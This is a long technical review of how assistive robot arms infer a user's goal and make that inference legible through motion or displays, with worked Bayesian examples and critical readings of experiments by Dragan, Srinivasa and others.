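# Legibility and Displayed Intent in Assistants That Act on Inferred Goals

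## How an assistant guesses a goal, and how its user can tell

A person steers a robot arm with a joystick toward a fork that lies beside a spoon. The arm's software guesses from the joystick movements which of the two the person wants, and adds its own steering toward the object it rates more likely. Roboticists call it shared autonomy when a user and an assistant steer the same machine at once. Some papers call it shared control, and *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey of the field by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), uses the two terms interchangeably.

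Users need this help because a robot arm can often move in six or more independent ways, while a joystick that suits a person with a motor impairment may offer only two. They have to keep switching which movements the stick controls. *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (Kronhardt, Pascher and Gerken, 2023) cites work by Herlant and colleagues in which this switching took up about 18% of task time. Three people who used such an arm every day told Herlant's team that they had given up using it for tasks as basic as eating and relied on caregivers instead.

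Assistance removes much of the work of steering a robot arm, but it adds uncertainty because the user cannot see the inferred goal, which is the assistant's current best guess about what the user wants. A user who wanted the fork could let go of the joystick if they knew the assistant had guessed correctly, and would push back at once if they knew it had guessed the spoon. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that without this knowledge, people keep steering after the robot has understood them, and notice a misunderstanding only after the arm has gone well off course. Designers have tried to show users the inferred goal through the arm's own motion and through displayed intent, which is an explicit signal such as a marker, a number, a sound or a sentence. The same problem arises with assistants built on language models, which may act on their interpretation of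 a request.

### From joystick movements to a belief

The assistant starts with a list of candidate goals. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, gave their robot every possible goal location before the interaction began. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, used cameras and an object detector to find the candidates in the scene. Either way, the assistant can only guess goals that are on the list. If the list contains only a fork and a spoon, and the person at the joystick wants the napkin under the fork, the assistant will still divide all its probability between the fork and the spoon.

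Those probabilities, one for each candidate, make up the assistant's belief. Each joystick input changes them through Bayes' rule:

new probability of goal g ∝ P(input | g) × old probability of goal g

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; a final division makes the probabilities add up to one. The middle term, the likelihood, is the chance that a person who wanted g would have made this input. To get it, researchers commonly use the Boltzmann model:

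P(input | g) ∝ exp(β × Q(input, g))

Here Q scores how well the input serves the goal. Mullen and colleagues use the negative of the squared distance that would remain to the goal after the move, so less distance scores higher. Liu and colleagues use the distance gained minus a penalty for effort. Because Q is in an exponent, inputs that serve a goal well are exponentially more probable under that goal than inputs that serve it badly. The constant β sets how much each input affects the belief about the goal. If β is zero, the model treats the user's inputs as random, so the belief never changes. At very high values, it describes a user who always picks the best possible move.

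Suppose the fork and the spoon each start with a probability of 0.5, and the person nudges the stick left, toward the fork. Under the model, a person who wanted the fork would make that nudge with probability 0.6, and one who wanted the spoon would make it with probability 0.3. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.30 and 0.15. Dividing each by their sum, 0.45, gives 0.67 for the fork and 0.33 for the spoon.

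A second nudge of the same kind raises the probability of the fork to 0.80, and a third raises it to 0.89. Each nudge doubles the odds in favor of the fork, from 2 to 1 after the first nudge to 4 to 1 and then 8 to 1. A mirror-image nudge to the right halves them. If the person wanted the spoon all along and the first three nudges were clumsy, three nudges to the right only bring the odds back to even, and it takes a fourth for the spoon to lead. An early correction therefore takes fewer nudges than a late one, which is a good part of the case for making the guess visible early.

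The resulting numbers can suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. Mullen and colleagues treat successive inputs as independent evidence once the goal is given. But a controller may run many times a second (Liu and colleagues ran theirs at 30), and thirty inputs from a person leaning on the stick for one second are hardly independent. The model of the user can also be wrong. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) had eight students guide a robot toward objects on a table. Some moved one joint at a time, which a model based on path length does not capture.

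In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, Brooks and Szafir (2020) gave each way of grasping an object a probability and added these up to get the probability of the object, so that a user who changed their grip would not seem to have chosen a different object. Their assistant began to help only when one object's probability passed 50%.

### Blending, and how motion can hide the guess

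The assistant must then turn its belief into motion. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, describe the double task: the robot has to predict the user's goal and help toward it, often without knowing the goal beforehand. A simple way to combine the two parties is blending, a weighted average of their commands:

u = (1 − α) × user's command + α × assistant's command

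The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Mullen and colleagues fixed it at 0.4, which gave the user more control than the assistant. In the system that Belsare and colleagues tested, α rises with the assistant's confidence in its guess.

Now let α be 0.5, and let the gripper hover between the two objects. The person pushes left toward the fork at 4 centimetres a second while the assistant commands 4 centimetres a second to the right, toward the spoon. The blend is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, so the arm stands still. The user and assistant are in conflict, but the user can't tell this from the motion, because the arm could also have stopped when a joint reached its limit.

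Other weights change what the user sees. Brooks and Szafir tested α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99. At 0.25, the same two commands would move the arm left at 2 centimetres a second, and the user would find it sluggish without knowing why. At 0.99, the arm would head for the spoon at nearly full speed. The user would easily notice the mistake but could barely correct it with the joystick, at least until the assistant's belief about the goal changed.

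Dragan and Srinivasa proved that a standstill traps the user only in a contrived case, where the assistant opposes every possible input with a command k times as strong and α equals 1/(k + 1) each time (0.5 when the commands are equally strong). In any other case, the user can get the arm moving again with a different input. But a person who cannot tell why the arm has stopped may not find that input quickly.

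It can also be hard for users to tell what the assistant has guessed when its movements agree with theirs. When the gripper is still far from the table, the fork and spoon lie in almost the same direction, so the arm goes roughly where the person pushes, whichever object the assistant has picked. Liu and colleagues measured this in a simulation with 20 participants, who steered a dot across a screen toward one of two objects set close together. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and participants had to say which object the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they were right in 54 of 100 trials, compared with about 50 expected by chance.

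Some assistants weigh all the possible goals instead of aiming at a single object. Mullen and colleagues used a rule that picks the command with the best average score across all goals, each weighted by its probability. With their squared-distance score and the probabilities worked out above, 0.67 for the fork and 0.33 for the spoon, the assistant steers toward a point a third of the way from the fork to the spoon. That may be sensible while the goal is uncertain, but the arm then heads for an empty part of the table, so a user can't identify its goal by following its heading.

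In the experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa, tasks took 30.1 seconds longer when the robot predicted the user's goal wrongly than when it predicted correctly, and the average task took only about 28 seconds. When the robot moved aggressively toward the wrong object, users soon pushed against it, which lowered the predictor's confidence, and the robot began to follow their inputs. Other users did not realise that they had lost control, because the robot had guessed correctly and they were following along. They thought its motion matched their own very well.

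### What a user needs to read

Roboticists distinguish between the legibility and the predictability of a robot's behaviour. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can tell the goal from the behaviour seen so far. Predictability is how well the behaviour matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, draw the same distinction and point out that exaggerated motion can raise legibility while lowering predictability. If a robot arm reaches straight for a fork near a spoon, its motion is predictable to someone who knows the goal, but for most of the way it could equally be going for the spoon. Swinging out wide on the fork's side would rule out the spoon early, but few people would expect that route. Researchers have expressed legibility as a formula that a robot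 can optimise. They have also applied the term to displays, where a marker on the fork makes the goal legible however the arm moves.

A user may need to know more than the robot's best guess. The fork is the best guess whether the robot's belief in it is 0.51 or 0.99, but the person would be wise to keep a hand on the joystick at 0.51 and could probably let go at 0.99. Mullen and colleagues therefore argue that a robot should also display the alternatives it still considers likely, and ask for guidance when it is unsure. The path can matter too. Brooks and Szafir give the example of an arm that briefly moves away from the right object to get around a joint limitation, which a user could easily mistake for a wrong guess. A marker on the fork would show the goal but not explain the detour, so they tested markers with and without the planned path.

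In most work on legible motion, as Liu and colleagues observe, the robot reveals a goal of its own. A bystander who watches it reach for one of two cups does not know which cup it will take and has to work this out from the motion. In this setting, by contrast, the person at the joystick already knows which object they want. The arm reveals a guess about that person's goal, and they can check the guess as soon as they can read it.

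This makes a clearly expressed mistake useful. If the arm veers unmistakably toward the spoon, the person can correct it, while a vaguer movement lets the error continue. This also means that experiments with bystanders answer only part of the question. They can show that people infer a goal from a movement, but a bystander has no joystick to release and isn't giving commands that conflict with the arm's movement.

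Participants in the 2012 experiment told Dragan and Srinivasa that they welcomed help as long as they could see that the robot had understood them correctly. Dragan and Srinivasa's later journal article, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), listed legibility of behaviour among the challenges for a robot that shares control with a user. A decade later, Kronhardt and colleagues' main recommendations for assistive arms still included legibility, along with the requirement that users be able to intervene when the robot makes a mistake.

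### How experiments measure the effect

Studies in this field are small and use different measures. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found no unified benchmark. Among the studies with more than two participants, the median was ten participants. Two papers that both report less effort or better cooperation may have measured quite different things.

Conflict is the most direct to compute, because the software records both the user's and the assistant's commands and can check whether they point in opposite directions. Dragan and Srinivasa instead compared the assistant's command with the arm's actual velocity. The product of the two is positive when the arm moves in the direction the assistant commands and negative when the user moves it the opposite way.

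Correction is harder to isolate. It means input that the user gives to change a wrong guess or the action that follows from it, and a log of joystick movements does not record why the user made them. Belsare and colleagues count how often the inferred goal switches during a trial. They reason that the software stays the same across conditions, so any difference must come from how people steer. This is reasonable, but a user who lets a wrong guess stand for the whole trial produces no switches. The study therefore also reports intent alignment, the share of time during which the inferred goal matches the user's actual goal, and this user would score badly on it. Liu and colleagues measure the average size of the joystick input, which combines corrections with the steering that people keep up because they are unsure.

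Brooks and Szafir measure yielding, where the user stops giving input and lets the assistant carry on, as the percentage of the arm's trajectory during which the user gives no command. They calculated it from successful grasps only, so it indicates how willing people were to hand over control on attempts that ended well. It leaves out any failed grasp in which the user let the arm continue with a mistake.

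Researchers mostly measure trust by asking participants about it. Belsare and colleagues had participants fill in seven-point scales after each condition. Every kind of feedback they tried improved alignment, but most kinds did not reliably raise trust over the version without feedback. A higher trust score is not necessarily a better outcome. Pagliarani and colleagues warn against confusing a person's trust in a robot with the robot's trustworthiness, which they define as the extent to which it supports appropriate reliance.

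Calibrated trust is reliance that is high when the assistant is right and low when it is wrong. Two people could both raise their questionnaire rating from 4 to 6 after the arm gains a display, yet rely on it differently. One lets go of the joystick when the display correctly names the fork and takes hold again when it wrongly names the spoon. The other lets go in both cases, which shows false confidence, or reliance on a wrong guess. An experiment could distinguish them by recording when people yield and when they intervene, separately for right and wrong guesses, with enough wrong guesses to compare. Confident wrong guesses matter most, since a confident assistant often takes a larger share of the steering. Liu and colleagues did not test that case directly, but they caution that clear, forceful motion toward the wrong object could make the error both more noticeable and harder for the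 user to ignore.

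## Robot motion planned to reveal its goal

### A model of the person watching

To choose a path that reveals its goal, a robot must predict what an observer would conclude from each part of the path. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) based this prediction on the assumption that people expect a robot to move efficiently. It argued that legibility and predictability often contradict each other, whereas earlier work had often treated legibility as a side effect of predictable motion. A few months later, *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) added a planner that produces legible paths. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) then combined the two papers and described the experiments in detail.

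Efficiency needs a number before a robot can use it. The model gives every path a cost, C, which stands for whatever the observer thinks the robot is keeping low. If people expect the gripper to take the shortest way, C is the length of the path. The most predictable path to a known goal is the cheapest one, and predictability falls exponentially as the cost rises:

predictability(path) = exp(−C(path))

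Legibility depends on the reverse inference, from the path to the goal. An observer has seen the gripper travel from its start S to some point Q and weighs the candidate goals by Bayes' rule, much as an assistant does after each joystick input. The missing piece is the chance that a robot heading for goal g would have started out in exactly this way. To get it, Dragan and Srinivasa take every possible path from S to g, count costly paths as exponentially less likely than cheap ones, and work out what share of the total begins with the stretch that the observer saw. There are infinitely many such paths, so they approximate each sum by the contribution of its cheapest path, which works well when the cost function is roughly quadratic. The result is:

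P(g | path so far) ∝ P(g) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_g(Q)) / exp(−V_g(S))

Here V_g(Q) is the cost of the lowest-cost route from Q to g, and P(g) is the probability of g before the robot moves. The numerator contains the total cost of reaching g by way of the observed part of the path, and the denominator contains the cost of going there directly. A goal stays probable as long as the observed motion has added little to the cost of reaching it.

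The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels, leaving P(g) × exp(V_g(S) − V_g(Q)), where the exponential measures how much nearer to g the gripper has come. The modelled observer's inference therefore depends only on where the gripper is now, and not on its route or heading, although people presumably use both.

The legibility score averages the true goal's probability over the whole movement:

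legibility(path) = ∫ P(g* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The true goal is g*, and f(t) is a weight such as T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. This weight is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end, so a path scores well if it reveals the goal early. Pagliarani and colleagues still defined legibility this way in October 2026.

### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative and come from the formula, not from the papers. The gripper is at (0, 0), its target, the fork, is at (1, 10), and the spoon is at (−1, 10). The observer initially considers the fork and spoon equally likely goals, and cost is path length.

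Halfway along the straight line to the fork, at (0.5, 5), the gripper is 5.025 units from the fork and 5.220 from the spoon. Both objects were 10.05 units away at the start, so those terms cancel, and the probability of the fork is

1 / (1 + exp(5.025 − 5.220)) = 0.55

Halfway through the direct trip, the observer can guess the goal little better than chance. If the gripper instead swings out to (2, 5), it is 5.099 units from the fork and 5.831 from the spoon, which gives the fork a probability of 0.68. The trip through that point is 10.48 units long, about 4% longer than the direct one.

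The legibility score rises by less, from about 0.53 for the straight path to about 0.58 for the detour. It is an average over the start and the quarter, half and three-quarter points, with weights that fall steadily to zero at the end. The rise is smaller because the earliest moments carry the most weight, and the gripper has hardly moved by then on either path.

Wider detours bring diminishing returns. A path through (4, 5) is 22% longer than the direct one and raises the halfway probability to 0.78. A path through (10, 5) is more than twice as long as the direct one but raises it to only 0.86. In this example, the modelled observer never gives the fork a probability above 0.88, even when the gripper touches it, because the objects are two units apart and so no point is more than two units closer to one than to the other.

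That absurd result depends on the unit of length. Measuring the same table in units a tenth the size makes every difference in distance ten times as large, and the halfway probabilities become 0.88 for the straight path and over 0.99 for the detour. The cost function has to capture both what people count as efficient and how strongly they expect efficiency, and only experiments with people can determine either.

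### Climbing the score, and when to stop

The planner starts from the cheapest path, which it stores as a string of waypoints. It calculates which small shift of each waypoint would raise the legibility score fastest, moves them all a little, and repeats:

new path = old path + (1/η) × M⁻¹ × gradient of the legibility score

The constant η keeps each step small. The matrix M spreads a shift at one waypoint over its neighbours, so the path bends smoothly.

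When there are two objects, the robot's path curves away from the one it is not reaching for. Animators have long used this kind of exaggeration to make a character's intentions clear, but here it emerged from the optimisation without Dragan and Srinivasa programming it in. The closer together the objects are, the wider the curve. If there are three objects in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, the most legible path is straight, since a curve to either side would suggest that it was reaching for one of the others. The planner may move the arm closer to an obstacle than people expect if that helps to distinguish the goals. It can also get stuck on a path that no small change improves, even though a better one exists.

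A more serious problem is that the planner may never stop exaggerating the motion. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, with two goals and a cost based on squared speed, the gradient always points away from the rival goal and never reaches zero at any finite distance, so moving the path farther outward always raises its score. A person watching would at some point decide that the arm is broken or has some other goal. The formula can't represent either possibility because it includes only the listed goals.

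Their remedy is a trust region, a set of paths predictable enough that the model of the observer still holds. The planner may raise legibility only while C(path) stays below a fixed limit. When a step would exceed the limit, the planner removes the part that increases C(path) and keeps the rest. In the fork and spoon example, a limit of 10.5 would permit the detour through (2, 5) and forbid the one through (4, 5), which is 12.2 units long. The limit can't be derived from the mathematics, so Dragan and Srinivasa looked for it by testing paths on people.

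### Online tests of the model and the limit

Their first experiment checked whether the two formulas match what people see. They showed 432 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, videos of a character reaching for one of two objects close together. The character was a dot on a screen, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, or a human whose head was cropped out to hide the gaze. Each character had two paths, one scoring higher on predictability and the other on legibility. HERB's two paths differed more in predictability (0.54 against 0.42) than in legibility (0.63 against 0.67).

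One set of participants drew the path they expected, watched the video, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the two matched. The predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher on average than the legible ones. This held for the dot and the human, but the robot HERB's legible path matched expectations at least as well as its predictable one.

To find out why, the researchers asked five local people without a technical background how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One person thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected the robot to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. A cost function that matches one observer's expectations may therefore not match another's.

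Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Wrong answers scored zero, and right answers scored more the earlier they came. Legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while guessing at random moments would have given 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but small; the choice of path explained about 2% of the variation in scores. The difference was smallest for the human character. Viewers of the human's legible reach usually guessed right but took longer to answer, perhaps because people have firm ideas about how other people move and lose confidence when a movement looks slightly off.

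The second experiment varied the cost limit. Dragan and Srinivasa made seven paths for the dot, one fully predictable and six with limits that doubled from 10 to 320. Each participant saw one path, slowed down to last 28 seconds. They recruited 320 people and kept 297 results. Every limit of 20 or more gave significantly more legible motion than the predictable path, and average legibility peaked at a limit of 40. This time the choice of path explained about a fifth of the variation.

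Contrary to their hypothesis, the score did not fall significantly beyond 40. The timing of individual answers may explain why. With very wide swings, most people answered at the start, when the dot veered to one side, and others waited until it arrived. Hardly anyone answered in between, so the measure could not show whether the middle of the path had confused them.

In a follow-up with 90 people, the researchers therefore showed the first half of a path and asked viewers to guess the goal, rate their confidence, and rate how strongly they believed the robot was going to neither object. Confidence and accuracy were higher at a limit of 40 than at either extreme. Belief in "neither" was significantly stronger at 320 than at 40. The printed p-value for the drop in confidence, 0.45, looks like a misprint because it does not fit the test statistic beside it. The p-value of 0.28 for the human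 character in the first experiment also looks like a misprint, because the text treats that result as significant.

These results support moderate exaggeration, but they do not give a limit that a robot could use elsewhere, because 40 is a cost on one scale, for one dot and one layout. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning the limit from each user or setting it by how ambiguous the scene is.

### How well the scores match people's guesses

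Other researchers proposed their own legibility scores, and usually tested each one by showing that its best path between two fixed points beat a rival's. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) designed a broader test in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*. They made a set of paths by hand, measured how often people guessed the goal of each, and checked whether ten scores from six papers ranked the paths in the same order as people's accuracy did. Because the paths were made by hand, no score had the advantage of being tested on paths it had produced.

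In the first test, 640 online participants watched a real robot arm reach for one of three coloured objects. Each person saw one of eight paths, first cut off after 25%, 50% and 75% of the way, and then complete. One of the eight was deliberately confusing. The rank correlation between each score and people's success at guessing the object was mostly around 0.5, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. Wallkotter and colleagues call this only medium agreement. Dragan and Srinivasa's score did about as well as the others.

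The score that most closely matched how well people guessed the robot's goal is itself calculated partly from people's guesses, so computing it takes as much work as running the experiment. Scores designed for reinforcement learning, where a robot learns by trial and reward, correlated negatively with how well people guessed. These scores subtract points for longer paths, but people guess better after seeing more of a path, so the penalty outweighed the part of the score that measured legibility.

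Among the scores that don't require people to guess the robot's goal, Wallkotter and colleagues recommend one by Bodden and colleagues that compares the direction of the gripper's movement with the direction of the goal. This information cancels out of Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, which may explain part of the difference.

The second test showed 102 people simulated videos of two paths, each filmed from three angles and stopped halfway. The angle changed how often people guessed correctly, but eight of the ten scores did not include it. Dragan and Srinivasa's score correlated negatively with the guesses because it rated the straight path as more legible and viewers disagreed. With only two paths and six videos, this is weak evidence against the formula. The evidence that angle matters is stronger, since a swing that looks wide from above can be almost invisible to someone sitting in line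 with the arm. Wallkotter and colleagues also used each score with its published settings, and some might have done better after tuning.

### Crowded tables

A table in use holds more than two or three objects. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch two Baxter robots reach for objects. One robot faced five objects in a row, and the other faced twenty bunched together. The arm stopped partway through each reach, and participants ranked their five best guesses about its target. The researchers compared a planner based on the work of Bodden and colleagues with their own, in which the target attracts the gripper and every other object repels it.

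With five objects, the two planners did about equally well. With twenty objects, participants' guesses were further from the right object under both planners. The new planner did significantly better there, but participants were still unsure where the arm was going after the first part of the reach.

Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues conclude that results from sparse tables do not carry over to cluttered ones, and their experiment supports this for the two planners they tested. However, it changed the number of objects and their spacing together, so it cannot show which caused the trouble. They did not test Dragan and Srinivasa's planner, but its formula suggests that it would struggle too. When an object has neighbours on every side, as with the middle one of three, the arm moves toward another object whichever way it swings.

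Participants' requests show how hard the problem is. Many found sharp turns confusing and wanted smoother motion, and many of these participants recommended straight lines, which legibility planners were meant to improve on. Some disliked how the older planner made the robot hover high above the table before dropping onto its target. Others complained of sudden stops, which the experiment itself had introduced. When motion cannot make the goal clear, Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that the robot give way or ask for clarification.

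### Adjustable expressiveness and legible plans

Exaggeration takes time and can confuse people, but a robot might need more of it at a crowded table than at an empty one. Most earlier planners produced a single path, the most legible they could find. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner with adjustable legibility. It uses a diffusion model, which generates data by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The model takes a setting between −1 and 1, where −1 produces the most ambiguous path, 0 the predictable one and 1 the most legible. A second diffusion model then turns the path into commands for the robot.

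To train the system, they generated many curves from the start to the goal and ranked them with a new score. The score converts the gripper's distances to all the goals into probabilities, based on the assumption that a gripper aiming for a goal is most likely to be close to it. In simulated reaching tasks with two blocks, legibility rose smoothly with the setting, and the arm always reached its block. At the top setting, the system roughly matched Legibility Diffuser, an earlier diffusion planner without this setting. For one target in the 3D task, the two scored 3.88 and 3.85 on a measure of how far the path stays from the wrong block, compared with 3.05 for a diffusion model with no legibility training.

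Shi and colleagues had no human participants. Their results show that the system follows its own score, but Wallkotter's comparison gives reason to doubt that people would rank the paths the same way. Someone also still has to choose the setting. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) similarly criticizes Legibility Diffuser for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is and relying on hand-tuned weights.

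*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) applies the idea to sequences of actions, such as loading, driving and unloading a truck. The method, which first appeared in a 2021 workshop paper, uses PDDL, a standard language that describes each action by what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. For each candidate goal, the method divides the length of the shortest plan by the length of the shortest plan that includes the actions seen so far. A ratio of one means the actions fit a shortest plan for that goal, and a lower ratio makes the goal less likely. An ordinary planner generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal, and the method picks the one with the highest average legibility after subtracting a penalty for length.

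They tried this on nine kinds of planning problem. Without the penalty, the chosen plans were on average 1.54 times as legible as the shortest plan and 2.09 times as long. In a block-stacking problem they were over six times as long, because pointless loops of actions could raise the score. This is the same problem as the robot arm's runaway exaggeration. A strong penalty removed the extra length, but also nearly all the gain in legibility. These figures, too, come from a simulated observer.

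### Whose expectations, which goals, and who is watching

The model depends on a cost function that describes what each observer considers efficient, and HERB's five visitors each had a different idea of that. A robot could learn the cost function from demonstrations, but in 2014 Dragan and Srinivasa considered this an open problem for robots with many joints. They also tried teaching people what motion to expect, which helped when the motion was fairly natural but much less when it was not.

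Observers may also lack facts that the robot has. Persiani and Hellström describe a scout robot that searches a dangerous building while its commander follows it on a map that shows no obstacles. If the robot goes around an obstacle, the commander could mistake the detour for a change of destination. They propose calculating a route's legibility from the commander's map and its efficiency from the robot's map.

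The list of goals is just as uncertain. If the list omits an object, nothing makes the planner steer away from it, so the path it scores as most legible could point straight at something a person considers a likely target.

People in these experiments could give the robot their full attention because they only had to watch and guess. This is still a common design. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), for example, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues asked 210 online participants to predict a four-legged robot's next action from short clips. People who work beside a robot must also attend to their own task, as in a later study in which participants filled tea orders with one. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) examines distraction in people who meet a robot in a hallway. It reports that the effects of legible motion depend on whether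 people are distracted and on what the motion conveys, which may be the robot's destination or the side on which it will pass.

Persiani and Hellström deleted random parts of the plan to simulate an observer who misses some actions. In a delivery problem, the legible plan was 3.08 times as legible as the shortest one when the observer saw everything, but only 1.15 times as legible when 80% of the plan was missing. In an intrusion-detection problem, deletion slightly increased the legible plan's advantage, from none to 1.16 times, so the effect of missed actions is hard to predict.

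An observer who pays full attention may still see only part of the movement. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) built a planner for several observers, each with a limited field of view. It counts only what each observer can see, and it can also hide the goal from observers whom the robot should not trust. In one simulated scene, the path that was most legible overall bypassed the observer's field of view and scored 0.333 for that observer, while a straight line scored 0.440 and the new planner's path scored 0.452. The gain over the straight line was small because staying in view for longer meant heading toward the wrong goals. The paths also grew more extreme the longer the optimiser ran, and the planner's objective has no equivalent of the trust region.

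The calculations usually start with every goal equally likely, but a user whose goal the robot is guessing may well assume that it has guessed correctly. Suppose, in the invented example, that a user who wants the fork is 90% sure the arm is going for it, when the arm has in fact chosen the spoon. If the arm makes the same 4% detour on the spoon's side, the formula gives the spoon a probability of only 0.19 at the halfway point, compared with 0.12 on a straight path. Exaggeration that is enough to inform a neutral bystander could therefore leave a trusting user falsely confident for most of the reach.

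## Working with and correcting a robot that moves legibly

Someone working with a robot may need to guess its goal to do their own task, and may also have to step in when it heads for the wrong object.

### Filling tea orders together

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) set up a make-believe coffee shop where 18 people worked with a two-armed robot to fill tea orders. For each order, the robot fetched one of four coloured cups, the person gathered the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins, and both put their items on a tray. The person could not usefully start until they knew which cup the robot was reaching for.

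Each round had four orders. Participants knew that the robot would fetch the two front cups first and then the two at the back, so they had to infer its goal only for the first and third orders, because only one cup remained in the row for the second and fourth. The front cups stood far apart, while the back cups stood close together and farther from the robot. This made the third order ambiguous, and the main timing results come from that order.

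After a practice round, each participant did three test rounds, each with a different kind of motion, in an order that varied between participants. They knew only that the robot was running three different "programs". In the predictable rounds, the arm took an efficient route to the cup. In the legible rounds, it followed a path that maximised the legibility score, swinging out to the side of the correct cup. The third kind, functional motion, only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. To produce it, a standard planner tried random arm positions until it had linked the start to the goal, and then shortened the path.

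The researchers measured coordination time from the moment the robot started moving until the person named the right colour or reached for the right ingredients. It was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. Coordination took much longer with functional motion than with either. On the first order, where the cups stood well apart, legible and predictable motion did equally well.

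The benefit was less clear in total task time, which ran until the last ingredient touched the tray. Functional motion again did worst, but the difference between legible and predictable motion was not significant (p = 0.27). Video recordings suggest that hesitation reduced the gain. Some people who had picked the right colour early looked back at the robot to make sure, and so gathered their ingredients more slowly.

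That p-value probably understates the evidence, because 15 of the 18 people finished sooner with legible motion. If the two motions were equally fast, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The paper reports 2 and 51 degrees of freedom, which means its test treated the 54 trials as if each came from a different person. A test that compared each person with themselves would have been more sensitive.

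Dragan and colleagues also recorded how long the person and the robot moved at the same time. Participants worked on the order while the arm was still moving, although the researchers had expected them to wait for the erratic functional motion to finish. Since the robot always took longer than the participants, this measure equalled the time participants spent gathering ingredients.

Participants rated functional motion below both predictable and legible motion on every scale, including fluency, trust and safety. Legible motion tended to score above predictable motion, with the largest difference in fluency and none in safety, but none of these differences was significant. When participants had to say which program was fastest, easiest and best, legible motion came out significantly ahead, and 12 of the 18 preferred it. Legible motion helped people coordinate sooner, but they did not trust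 it measurably more than predictable motion.

The planner for functional motion gives a different path each time it runs, so the researchers generated a few and tested the one with the lowest legibility score. Participants said the robot seemed to be picking a cup at random or searching, and one said it had "tricked me". The poor results for functional motion show how much a misleading path can disrupt joint work, but an average path from the same planner might have done less harm.

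The experiment also favored legible motion because all the movements had the same duration, so the detour added no time. A robot with a fixed top speed would arrive later if it took the detour.

### When useful motion seems expected

Participants also rated how predictable each motion was, and they tended to rate the legible motion higher than the predictable one. The predictable motion should have scored higher because it was efficient, especially as the robot had used it in the practice round. Some participants described the legible motion as natural or direct, and some described the predictable motion as inefficient. One participant even complained that the predictable motion had first headed for the other cup, though it had not.

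People found one motion easier to work with and then believed it was also the one they would have expected, which Dragan and colleagues call rationalisation.

If the need to infer the goal causes this, it should disappear when people already know the goal. The researchers showed 16 people online a motion from the practice round and asked them to imagine how the robot would reach for the cup in the ambiguous order. They then watched videos of the predictable and legible motions and chose the one that better matched what they had imagined. They chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time.

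The follow-up is weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.025 suggests. If each person chose once, 70% means 11 people out of 16, and the p-value would be about 0.1. The reported p-value fits 22 choices out of 32, as if everyone had chosen twice, and two choices by the same person are not independent. The follow-up also changed more than the need to guess, because people watched a screen instead of working beside the arm and picked one of two motions instead of rating each.

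In the main experiment, ratings of predictability and legibility were strongly correlated (r = 0.91), which the researchers take as further support. But the correlation includes ratings of the functional motion, which people rated low on both measures. That alone would produce a high correlation, even if nobody had rationalised anything.

Participants' answers may well be rationalisations, which complicates the use of questionnaires. A user who reports that an assistant moved as expected may mean only that the task went well. To find out whether people can predict a movement, researchers need to ask them before they see it.

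### Supervising a robot that makes mistakes

The robot in the coffee shop never reached for a wrong cup. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew the right goal and had to stop the robot when it headed for a wrong one. A robot arm picked up coloured shapes and tried to put each into the hole of the same colour. Participants could take hold of the arm and guide it whenever they saw fit.

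Sixty people each supervised 64 trials, with ten people in each of six conditions that combined two success rates with three kinds of motion. The robot's own plan would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. Half of the failing plans took the arm to a hole of the wrong colour, and the rest missed the holes but ended near the correct one. The motion was predictable, legible or deliberately illegible. In illegible motion, the arm first moved toward holes that were not its target.

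The robot followed a fixed script, though participants believed it was learning from them. They also believed they would earn a bonus for each success, but everyone received the full bonus.

The researchers found no evidence that people corrected legible motion earlier than predictable motion. They had expected earlier corrections because legible motion let people see sooner where the arm was going. With the more competent robot, corrections came after an average of 13.6 seconds for legible motion and 13.5 seconds for predictable motion.

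The robot's record made a larger difference. When the motion was legible, people stopped the competent robot with 16% of its path left and the less competent one with 4% left. The figures for predictable motion were similar, at 14% and 5%. With illegible motion, the paper reports no such difference. The statistical tests treated about 1,950 corrections as independent, although they came from 60 people, so the p-values for timing are too small.

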